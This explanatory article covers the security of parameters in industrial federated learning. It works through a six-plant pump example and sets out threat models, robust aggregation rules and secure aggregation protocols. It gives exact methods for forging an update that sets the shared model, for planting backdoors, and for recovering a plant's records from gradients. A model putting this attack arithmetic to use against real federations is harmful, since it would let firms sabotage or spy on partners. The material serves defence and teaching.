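# Security of model parameters in industrial federated learning: tampering, leakage and unprotected aggregation

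## How industrial federated learning works and who can reach the parameters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without any party handing its data to another. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a central computer. That computer combines the parameters into a shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They worked at Google and were thinking of mobile phones, where the text people type would help to train a keyboard's word predictions but includes passwords and private messages.

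Siemens and Katulu's *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023), a white paper by the German engineering group and a Hamburg software start-up, lists several reasons manufacturers keep their data in-house. Production data counts as intellectual property, export-control rules cover some of it where a product has both military and civilian uses, and the timestamps of a listed company's production line can reveal how the business is doing. Federated learning removes the need to pool this data, but the model parameters still travel. An attacker may alter them in transit or at either end, or study them for traces of the training records.

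### A round of training in six plants

Suppose that six plants, A to F, belong to six different firms and run the same type of pump. Each plant records vibration, bearing temperature, pressure and motor current, and notes which pumps failed within the following two weeks. Failures are rare, so no plant has seen many. The six agree to train one model that turns the readings into a probability of failure, and they hire a software company to run the *server*, the computer that collects and combines their contributions. The plants are the *participants* (the technical literature calls them clients). Training then repeats a cycle, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide into five steps:

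1. The server selects the participants for the round. With six plants it selects all of them.
2. The server sends each plant the current shared model and the instructions for training it.
3. Each plant trains its copy on its own pump records. The difference between the model it received and the model it now has is its *update*.
4. Each plant sends its update, or the changed model, which amounts to the same thing, and the server combines the six. This is *aggregation*.
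5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The usual rule for step 4 is the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of participants, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that plant $k$ holds after its training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of records it trained on and $n$ is the total for all plants. The plant's update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, so the rule can also be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$. Suppose the parameter that multiplies the vibration reading is 0.50 when the round begins.

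| Plant | Records | Weight in the average | Value after local training | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| E | 800 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F | 200 | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.40 |

The weighted average is 0.53, and all six plants start the next round from that value. Plant F, whose pumps evidently behave unusually, has little effect on the average. The weights depend on record counts that the server cannot verify, because it never receives the records.

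An update may carry one training step or hundreds. In a single step, plant $k$ computes the gradient $g_k$, the direction in which the model's error on its records grows fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, so that $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$ with step size $\eta$. Anyone who knows $\eta$ can compute the gradient from the update. FedAvg lets participants take more steps before they report. With $E$ passes over the data in batches of $B$ records, a plant takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps; with five passes and batches of 40, plant A takes 500 and plant F takes 25. The update then adds up many small moves, each computed from a slightly different model, so it is less closely tied to any one record. McMahan and colleagues noted that in a simple model of word counts, the non-zero entries of one gradient show exactly which words a person typed, while the sum of many gradients from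 a dense network is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible.

Their experiments also explain why the server has to send out the whole model in every round. They trained two digit-recognition networks and averaged the parameters. The result was poor when the networks started from different random points, but when they started from the same point, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network. Every plant therefore holds a complete, current copy of the shared model.

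In the simplest version, the server receives six readable updates and averages them. The averaging rule does not depend on who sent an update, which McMahan and colleagues considered good for privacy because phones could report anonymously. For a group of factories it is also a weakness, because the server will average a forged update like any other. *Unprotected aggregation* means that the server receives readable updates, does not check where they came from, or both. Protections include encryption that lets the server see only the sum, digital signatures, added noise and averaging rules that discount extreme values. Each works against some attackers but not others.

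### Small and large federations

The six plants form a *small federation*, in which a few organisations know one another by name and all take part in every round. The literature calls this setting cross-silo. Phones form a *large federation*, or cross-device setting, in which the server draws a random sample of devices for each round. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives sizes of up to about a hundred participants for small federations and up to millions for large ones. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, from a population of at least a million.

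An attacker who controls one plant has far more influence on the model than one who controls one phone. Suppose ten million phones train a model over 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 phones sampled in each. A given phone has a one in ten thousand chance of selection per round, so it takes part 0.1 times on average over the whole training, and when it does, it supplies about a thousandth of that round's average. Plant A supplies two fifths of the average in every round. Avent and colleagues accordingly judge that an attacker with one participant may be insignificant in a large federation but could have an enormous effect in a small one. An attacker in a small federation can also watch how the shared model responds and adjust the next update, whereas someone with a single phone usually has only an out-of-date copy. Averaging over six plants hides each participant's update much less well than averaging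 over a thousand phones.

One advantage of small federations is that every participant is identified, so the server can require a signature from each plant and the firms can sign contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on small federations and found trust between organisations among the obstacles. The remedies they collected included a central coordinator and legal contracts. A contract may restrain a plant's managers, but it does not stop an intruder on the plant's computers.

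### Industrial uses, in operation and in studies

The best-documented industrial system in operation inspects circuit boards at two Siemens factories, in Erlangen and Amberg. The factories train a shared model on process data from their production lines to correct the mistakes of the automatic cameras that check the soldering. Siemens and Katulu, which built the system, report that in operation the model's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, rose from 84% to 98%, and its recall, the share of true cases it finds, from 77% to 95%. Katulu received both factories' initial data sets to develop the first model, so the federation did not at first strictly follow the principle of keeping data local. Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026) still describes two plants, with locations in China to come. A newer method, which shares some parameters and keeps others local to each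 plant, was still in laboratory tests in June 2026.

Nearly everything else is a study, usually one that divides an existing data set among simulated sites. For predictive maintenance, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, spread real milling records over three simulated sites, all of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The shared model predicted tool wear from sensor signals with an average error of 17.90 micrometres, against 16.40 for a model trained on the pooled data. Models trained at each site alone had errors of 19.21, 33.28 and 27.58. The site with the best data therefore gained little, which raises the question of why a strong participant would join. Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues (2026), in *FedCMAPSS*, built a benchmark of five tasks for predicting the remaining life of engines from a widely used NASA data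 set. For defect detection, *FedTR* (2026) proposes a method of visual inspection across manufacturing plants that uses transfer learning (the reuse of what a model has learned elsewhere) to make up for scarce images.

*Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (Rittig, 2025) simulated chemical companies with proprietary data and trained models of liquid mixtures and of a distillation column. The jointly trained models were significantly more accurate than those of any single company. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) reported on three plants, where the shared model had mean squared errors of 28.7, 36.2 and 41.8, against 78.2, 165.7 and 83.6 for models that the plants trained alone. These results call for caution because the shared model also beat the model trained on pooled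 data at every plant, although the paper treats pooling as the upper bound. The paper also acknowledges an industrial partner for data from one operating facility, so the three "independent" plants may be three portions of one site's records.

The *Survey of Federated Learning for Cyber Threat Intelligence in Industrial IoT* (2025) covers 154 publications on detecting attacks in networks of industrial devices. Its comparison of aggregation methods relies on public benchmark datasets such as CICIDS2017 and Bot-IoT, so intrusion detection also counts as a research use. *Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains* (2026) adds collaborative planning and energy management as uses. According to the paper, success depends on shared data standards and on consortia whose members have a reason to cooperate. None of this shows wide adoption. Kuo and colleagues found that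 small federations were still limited in practice. Their interviewees' specific applications were in healthcare and finance, and no interviewee was listed under manufacturing.

### Who can reach the parameters

An attacker might sabotage the pump model so that it misses failures or raises so many false alarms that operators ignore them. An attacker might also plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, the model could work well except that it classifies a faulty pump as healthy whenever the motor current shows a certain ripple. A competitor may care more about the process data behind the updates, which might reveal operating hours or throughput, or it may want the model itself, which was trained on years of records from six plants.

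The table lists five positions from which someone could pursue these aims. Avent and colleagues define the participant and the server by who controls the machine, "either by design or by compromising the device", so "plant C" can mean its management or an intruder on its network. *PQ-FLCom* (Castiglione, Loia and colleagues, 2026) describes the outsider, and the threat model in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes participants who collude with the server. The entries assume unprotected aggregation unless otherwise noted.

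| Attacker | What it can read | What it can change | What it might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Every update and shared model that crosses an unencrypted link | Any message on a link without authentication: it can alter, replace, drop or replay updates and shared models | Sabotage, a backdoor, a plant's process data, a copy of the model |
| Participant | The shared model in every round, and its own update | Its own update, its training records and the record count it reports | Sabotage of a competitor's maintenance, a backdoor, hints about the other plants' data, the model without an honest contribution |
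| Curious server (follows the protocol but tries to learn the data) | Every update, with the name of the plant that sent it, and every shared model | Nothing | The plants' process data, the model |
| Dishonest server (breaks the protocol) | The same messages, plus whatever the plants send back in reply to an altered model | The shared model, even a different version for each plant; the weights; the choice of participants | One chosen plant's process data, a backdoor, sabotage |
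| Participants who collude with the server | The server's messages, joined to the colluding plants' own updates and any secret keys they hold | Whatever the server and the colluding plants control | A particular competitor's process data |

Encrypting the link keeps outsiders on the network from reaching the parameters, but the server can still access them because the encryption ends there. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers mostly assume the server is trustworthy, although it may be curious or an intruder may have hijacked it. In the Siemens system, the server runs on Katulu's platform in a public cloud, so trusting the server means trusting another company's staff and security.

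Collusion is the least obvious entry. Suppose, in the pump example, that an encrypted protocol shows the server only the weighted sum of the six updates, +0.03. If plants A to E tell the server their own weighted contributions, which add up to +0.022, the remaining +0.008 must be F's. Dividing it by F's weight of 0.02 gives F's exact update, +0.40. Five plants that know the weights could do this without the server, since they all receive the averaged model. In a federation of two, like the one in Erlangen and Amberg, each plant could do it alone. The damage in that federation would be slight, because one firm owns both factories and the software adds noise to the parameters before uploading them.

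### A threat model in writing

Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut consider two of the table's five attackers, the network outsider and the curious server. They assume that the server is curious but follows the protocol, and that the plants are non-malicious and train correctly. They rely on encrypted channels and authenticated endpoints to deal with eavesdropping, replayed messages and interception on the network. Their assumptions exclude a dishonest server, and they leave tampering by participants for later work.

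Within that scope they conclude that nobody can infer an individual plant's data, directly or indirectly. The conclusion is stronger than the design supports. Each plant encrypts its parameters so that the server can add them up in encrypted form, and a decryption function then recovers the sum. Privacy therefore depends on who holds the key to that function, because a server that held it could decrypt each plant's parameters separately. The averaged model also goes back to all three plants and may carry traces of their data. The authors mention differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit such traces, as a possible future addition.

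A threat model like theirs is reasonable for three plants of one company, where nobody gains from spoiling the model, but for the six firms in the pump example it would leave out the plants with the clearest motive to do so.

### Why industry has put availability first

Security specialists speak of three goals: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (the system works when people need it). Industry has traditionally put availability first and integrity second, as Castiglione and colleagues note, with confidentiality often far behind. This order makes sense for machines that run a physical process, because a controller that loses contact with its pumps can spoil a batch or endanger people within minutes. A false reading is nearly as bad, because the controller acts on it. Old readings were worth little to thieves, who had trouble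 reaching them while plant networks had no connection to the outside. Encryption and signatures also take computing time and bandwidth, which can reduce availability on weak or real-time devices.

Castiglione and colleagues argue that internet-connected factories now have to consider confidentiality, integrity and availability, and federated learning strengthens their case. Training runs beside the control system, so a failed round doesn't stop the pumps, and the plants repeat it the next day. Tampering is more serious because a tampered model reaches all six plants at once. Siemens and Katulu test each new shared model on the factory's own data before it goes to the shop floor, which should catch crude sabotage, but a backdoor is designed to pass such tests. Confidentiality also matters more because every round sends parameters off site to a server that a third party may run.

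Castiglione and colleagues propose three levels of protection for the link between participant and server. Level 0 provides only availability, level 1 adds digital signatures, and level 2 adds encryption. An operator who ranks the goals in the traditional order of availability, integrity and confidentiality might well stop at level 1, where any change to an update can be detected but anyone on the line can still read it. Level 2 prevents eavesdropping on the link, but the server still decrypts every update, and a plant with a valid key can sign a poisoned one.

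## What can be proved about plain averaging

Plain averaging has two weaknesses that can be proved by arithmetic alone. A single participant can set the average to any value by sending a false update, and an update can contain the record that produced it. These proofs show what an attacker can do under stated assumptions, but not how often such attacks happen or how well they work against a large model in training.

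### One false participant can set the average

Suppose the six plants have equal weights and five of them compute honest updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 for one parameter. The sixth sends −17. The average of all six is −2, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, twice as far as the honest average of 1.0 would have moved it in the right one. The median is still 1.0.

The attacker can calculate the −17. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule tolerates even one false participant (the literature calls such participants Byzantine). A linear rule multiplies each update $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero weight $\lambda_i$ and adds the results, so every weighted average is one. To make the result equal a target $U$, participant $n$ sends

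$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\right)$$

When the server adds the contributions, the honest ones cancel and $U$ remains. With weights of one sixth, honest values that sum to 5.0 and a target of −2, the attacker submits 6 × (−2) − 5.0 = −17. The formula applies to every parameter at once, so the attacker can replace the whole shared model with one it chooses.

To set the average exactly, the attacker has to know the rule, its own weight and the weighted sum of the other updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows all of this and that several attackers can cooperate. A real plant sees only the averaged model, after the round has ended, so it has to estimate the sum. A rough estimate is enough, because the average misses the target by exactly the error in the estimate. In the earlier example with unequal weights, plants A to E together contributed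 +0.022. If plant F, with a weight of 0.02, wants an average of −0.10, it has to send −6.1. If it assumes that the others contribute nothing, it sends −5 and gets −0.078. Plant A, with a weight of 0.40, needs to send only −0.285 to reach −0.10, which is much less conspicuous. Any plant can also raise its weight by overstating its record count.

The server could defeat the attack by setting the false participant's weight to zero but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it would first have to identify that participant.

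### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both treat each parameter separately. The *median* takes the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values when the number is even. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end removes −17 and 1.1, and the other four average 0.975. The median stays within the range of the honest values if fewer than half the participants are false. The trimmed mean does too if the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are false participants.

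Yin and colleagues also proved how accurate the rules are. Let $m$ participants hold $N$ records each, all from the same distribution, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the participants be false. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller, up to constants and logarithms, than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nm}}$$

The first term is the unavoidable error caused by the false participants, and the second is the ordinary error from having a finite amount of data. The trimmed mean reaches this limit. So does the median when each participant has at least about as many records as there are participants, a condition six factories can easily meet. The assumption that all the data come from the same distribution is much harder for factories to meet.

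*Krum*, the remedy that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Here $n$ is the number of participants, not records, and $f$ is the number of false participants the server wants to withstand. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts only the update with the lowest total. With six plants and $f=1$, the server uses three neighbours. In the example, each update of 1.0 scores 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.03 each, and the update of −17 scores about 968, so the server adopts 1.0.

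The totals must leave out the distant updates, because otherwise two attackers could work together. One would send an extreme value that drags the overall average far away, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's choice points, on average, in a direction that reduces the model's error, provided that

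$$n > 2f + 2$$

Up to $f$ of an update's $n-f-2$ neighbours may be false, which leaves at least $n-2f-2$ honest ones. The proof needs at least one honest neighbour, so with six plants it holds for one false participant but not for two. With four plants, it does not hold even for one, because each update then has a single neighbour, which may be the attacker's. If the honest values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, an attacker who sends 1.501 gives the outlying 1.5 a very close neighbour, and the server adopts either 1.5 or 1.501.

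The proof also requires that honest updates not scatter too widely around the true gradient. For six plants and one attacker, the scatter must be less than about a quarter of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks near the end of training, so the guarantee can fail then even if there are enough plants for the number of attackers.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulate a federation of four aircraft operators. The server can compute Krum once $n \ge f+3$, which four participants satisfy, but Krum's original guarantee requires at least five. They therefore treat their results as purely empirical.

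A newer proof by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, counts one more neighbour and needs only $n > 2f$. Its guarantee is weaker, however. It caps the squared distance between Krum's output and the honest average at a multiple of the honest updates' variance, but does not ensure that the model improves. For four plants and one attacker, the multiple is about 8.7. This limit is useful if the honest plants nearly agree, but it rules out little if they differ widely.

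| Rule | Condition | False participants covered by four plants | By six plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | None suffices | 0 | 0 |
| Median | $n > 2f$ | 1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, cutting $f$ values at each end | $n > 2f$ | 1 | 2 |
| Krum, proof by Blanchard and colleagues | $n > 2f+2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Krum, weaker guarantee by Bareilles and colleagues | $n > 2f$ | 1 | 2 |

With four plants and one value cut at each end, the trimmed mean is the median, since both average the two middle values. The same is true with six plants and two values cut at each end.

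*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that these head counts apply to the participants present in a given round. If two of the six plants are offline for maintenance, Krum loses its original guarantee until they return.

Weights can also undo the protection. A server may keep the weights from the averaging formula and compute a weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this on real divisions of medical data, including six dermatology centres, one of which held 53.4% of the training images. The weighted median always returned that centre's update, whether the centre was honest or not. No pump plant holds more than half the records, but if plant B misses a round, plant A's share rises from 40% to 57%. Malkani advises counting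 each participant equally when identifying suspicious updates, then applying the weights only to the updates that remain.

### Why the rules also discard honest plants

All three rules treat unusual values as suspicious. In the pump example with six honest plants, F's update was +0.40 and the others ranged from −0.10 to +0.10. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end discards F's. The median would be the same even if F had sent +40. But F may be honest and run its pumps on a thicker fluid, so that vibration means something different there. The shared model would then never learn that difference.

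*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with seven honest participants, four holding the value −1 and three holding +1. The true mean is close to zero, but the median and Krum both return −1, ignoring the other three participants. In a digit-recognition test with 20 honest participants whose data differed and were unevenly spread over the digits, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%.

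How much influence a site lost depended on how far its update lay from the rest, so small plants aren't always the ones that lose influence. When every hospital in Malkani's heart-disease data was honest, the aggregation rules discounted the smallest one, which had 30 patients. In the dermatology data, the unweighted median cut the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that, in general, no aggregation rule can tell an unusual plant from a false one. Suppose that plant C sends −1, plant F sends +1 and the other four send 0, and that the server is told that one of the six is false. The average of the honest values is −0.2 if F is false and +0.2 if C is false. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.2 in one of them. The squared error is then at least 0.04, a quarter of the honest values'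 variance of 0.16. Bareilles and colleagues show that when $f$ of $n$ participants are false, no rule can guarantee a ratio of squared error to variance below $f/(n-2f)$, which is a quarter for one false participant in six.

Over a whole training run, the same ambiguity puts a floor under the error. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of false participants and let $\zeta^2$ limit the variance of the honest participants' gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training method there are cases in which the final model's error exceeds the optimum by at least an amount of order

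$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds do not help, because the number of rounds does not appear in the limit.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, made the limit more realistic. They let the variance of the honest gradients consist of a constant part $G^2$ and a part that grows with the squared length of the average gradient, at a rate $B^2$. No method can then work at all unless

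$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then the error is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

$B^2$ must stay below 4 if one plant in six is false, and below 2 if one in four is. At $B^2=3$, the minimum error for the six plants is four times as large as at $B^2=0$. An honest majority is therefore enough only when the honest participants' data are sufficiently alike.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, before applying the median or Krum. This reduces the error to the smallest order that the limit permits. Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception to this limit. If one model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data perfectly, all the honest gradients shrink to zero together, and a false update eventually stands out.

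Plain averaging is sometimes the better choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who mislabel their records but otherwise follow the protocol, such as a plant that records failed pumps as healthy and then trains as instructed. Such a plant's update can differ from the honest ones only by a limited amount, so it cannot carry out the unlimited attack that Blanchard and colleagues proved possible. Peng and colleagues proved that the mean has a lower error than the leading robust rules in this situation if the honest participants' data differ enough. For the six firms, much therefore depends on whether someone can forge an update or only corrupt the records behind it. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage either does in practice.

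### A gradient can contain its input

The other proof concerns confidentiality. Consider one neuron in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input. It multiplies the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ by its weights, adds a constant called the bias and passes on the result:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$$

Let $L$ be the model's error on one record, and call $e = \partial L/\partial s$ the error signal, which is how strongly the error responds to this neuron's sum. By the chain rule,

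$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = e\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

The gradient of each weight is the input times the error signal, and the gradient of the bias is the error signal alone. Dividing one by the other gives the input exactly:

$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial W}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

Suppose a plant trains on one pump reading, a bearing temperature of 72 °C and a vibration of 3.1 mm/s, and the error signal is 0.2. The weight gradients are 14.4 and 0.62, and the bias gradient is 0.2. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get 72 and 3.1. The same division works on the model update without knowing the step size η, because the update is the gradient times −η, and η cancels.

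The attacker can recover the plant's readings only if the layer has a bias, the error signal is not zero, and the layer is the first in the network, since a later layer would reveal only intermediate values. If the plant rescales its readings before training, the attacker recovers the rescaled ones. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit this observation to work from 2017 and 2020 and build a stronger attack on it in *No More Guessing*.

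A plant normally trains on many records at once. Add a second reading, 80 °C and 5.0 mm/s, with an error signal of 0.1:

| | Temperature weight | Vibration weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from (72, 3.1), signal 0.2 | 14.4 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| Gradient from (80, 5.0), signal 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 22.4 | 1.12 | 0.3 |

The division now gives 74.7 and 3.73, a blend of two thirds of the first reading and one third of the second. In general, each record's weight in the blend is its share of the total error signal. Error signals can also have opposite signs. If the second error signal were −0.1, the division would give 64 and 1.2, which are outside the range between the two readings.

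An attacker who sees 74.7 and 3.73 has no obvious way to tell that the reading never came from a pump. Diana and colleagues point out that errors in reconstructed tables are generally harder to spot than errors in reconstructed photographs, because a wrong row of numbers looks like any other row, while a person can see that a photograph is jumbled.

A blend can still reveal individual records. In networks with the common ReLU activation, a neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, and a record that produces a negative sum contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that record exactly. Other neurons give different blends of the same records, and an attacker can combine these blends. How many records attackers actually recover this way depends on the model and the batch size, and must be measured.

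### What a participant learns by subtraction

A plant acting alone can make the same kind of subtraction that plants A to E used to isolate F's update, but it can remove only its own contribution. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, write down what follows for $c$ participants with equal weights. If $G$ is the averaged gradient and $G_{\text{own}}$ the participant's own, the average of everyone else's is

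$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

With unequal weights, a participant of weight $\lambda$ can compute the weighted average of the others' updates as $(\Delta - \lambda\Delta_{\text{own}})/(1-\lambda)$, where $\Delta$ is the averaged update. In the pump example, plant A subtracts its share of 0.016 from the total of +0.03, divides by 0.6 and finds that the other five moved the parameter by +0.023 on average, but it cannot tell which of them moved it furthest.

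Krum reveals more to participants than plain averaging does. The server adopts one plant's update whole, so every participant can calculate that update from the change in the shared model, without having to subtract its own. Participants do not learn whose update it was, although firms that know one another's machines might guess.

With two participants, $c-1$ is 1, and $R$ is exactly the other plant's gradient. Suppose two plants each take one training step on one record. The averaged gradients for the neuron above are 10.2, 0.46 and 0.15, and the first plant's own are 6.0, 0.30 and 0.1. The first plant doubles the averages and subtracts its own values to get 14.4, 0.62 and 0.2. It then divides the first two results by the third to get the other plant's pump readings, 72 °C and 3.1 mm/s.

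## What encrypted aggregation guarantees and what it leaves open

A server that receives readable updates can run the same division on every plant's gradient, but it doesn't need to see individual updates to average them. Each plant can multiply its update by its record count and report the product. In the pump example, the six products add up to 300 and the record counts to 10,000, which gives the average of +0.03. The server needs only those two totals. Cryptography can supply them without revealing the individual numbers, and so can special processors, under different conditions.

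### Masks that cancel in the sum

In *secure aggregation*, each plant hides its update behind random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates together. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) described the standard protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Suppose plants A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps every result between 0 and 99, so −12 becomes 88. Each pair of plants agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. A and B draw 31, A and C draw 58, and B and C draw 12. In each pair, the plant whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

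| Plant | Update | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 31 + 58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 31 + 12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 58 − 12 | 32 |

The messages add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100. That remainder equals 4 + 7 + 2 because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server cannot recover the individual updates from the messages. Updates of 0, 13 and 0 would have produced the same three messages if the masks had been 0, 93 and 75, and the same holds for any other three updates that add up to 13. Because the masks are uniformly random, all these possibilities fit the messages equally well. If plant C reveals its two masks to the server, the server can remove them, leaving 35 from A and 76 from B. The mask of 31 shared by A and B still hides both updates, so the server and C learn only that those updates add up to 11.

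Model updates are decimals, so each plant limits their size, scales them and rounds them to whole numbers. The modulus must be large enough to hold the total, which takes 19 bits for 16-bit values from six plants. By the formula of Bonawitz and colleagues, a masked update of about a million parameters is then some 19% larger than an unmasked one.

A model with a million parameters needs a million masks for each pair, but the plants don't have to exchange them. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Plant A picks a secret number $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and plant B picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$, where $g$ is a public element of a suitable mathematical group. Both can compute

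$$s_{AB} = H\big((g^b)^a\big) = H\big((g^a)^b\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, while an onlooker who sees only $g^a$ and $g^b$ cannot. Each plant then feeds $s_{AB}$ into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into as many random-looking numbers as the model has parameters.

### When a plant drops out

Suppose that B's connection fails after the plants have agreed on their masks. The server receives 93 from A and 32 from C, which add up to 25 modulo 100, although the unmasked values, 4 and 2, add up to 6. The extra 19 comes from the uncancelled masks that A and C share with B, +31 in A's message and −12 in C's.

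To remove it the server needs B's secret key, from which it can recompute both masks. B therefore splits the key among the plants in advance by *secret sharing*, a method that Adi Shamir devised in 1979. Let the key be 17, and let any two of the three plants be able to rebuild it. B draws a random slope, here 40, and works modulo the prime number 101:

$$f(x) = 17 + 40x \pmod{101}$$

Plant A gets $f(1) = 57$, B keeps $f(2) = 97$ and C gets $f(3) = 36$. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a slope that gives the same share. Two shares determine the line, so the server can compute the key from the shares of A and C as $(3 \times 57 - 36)/2$, which is 17 modulo 101. A threshold of $t$ works the same way with a polynomial of degree $t-1$.

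This repair can expose B's update if B was only slow. If its message of 88 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can add 31, subtract 12 and recover B's update, 7. A dishonest server could get the same result by pretending that B had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues fix this weakness with a second mask that each plant draws independently. If these individual masks are 20, 45 and 66, the messages become 13, 33 and 98. Each plant also splits the seed of its individual mask into shares. At the end, the surviving plants give the server shares of the individual seed for every plant whose message arrived, and shares of the secret key for every plant whose message did not. They never release both for the same plant. With B missing, the server adds 13 and 98, subtracts 20 and 66, then subtracts the leftover 19 to get 6, the correct sum for A and C. If B's message of 33 arrives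 later, the server can remove the pairwise masks but is left with 52, which is 7 plus an unknown 45.

The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Each plant sends the server two signed public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other plants. The server passes them on.
2. Each plant splits its masking key and its individual seed into shares, encrypts each share for the plant that is to hold it, and sends them through the server.
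3. Each plant sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived, and every remaining plant signs that list.
5. The plants check one another's signatures and release the shares that the server needs to unmask the sum.

When thousands of participants are absent, the server takes a long time to rebuild their masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) aims to remove this bottleneck. With six plants, the server has few masks to rebuild.

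### What the proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues prove security by simulation. They show that someone who knew only the colluding plants' own updates and the sum of the other plants' updates could produce messages that no efficient test distinguishes from those the server and the colluding plants see during a round. The real messages therefore reveal nothing beyond that sum. Against a curious server, this holds as long as fewer than $t$ plants collude with it. If fewer than $t$ plants stay until the end, the server learns nothing at all.

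A dishonest server is harder to deal with, because it can tell some plants that B dropped out and others that B is present. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that double masking protects B only if the server is honest and consistent on this point. The signed list in step 4 enforces consistency. To deceive the plants, the server needs $t$ signatures on each of two different lists. An honest plant signs one list and a colluding plant may sign both, so $n$ plants, $n_C$ of them colluding, supply at most $n + n_C$ signatures. The deception fails if

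$$2t > n + n_C$$

which is the condition in the theorem. For six plants it gives the following choices:

| Threshold $t$ | Plants that may drop out | Plants that may collude with a dishonest server | Fewest honest updates in the sum, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
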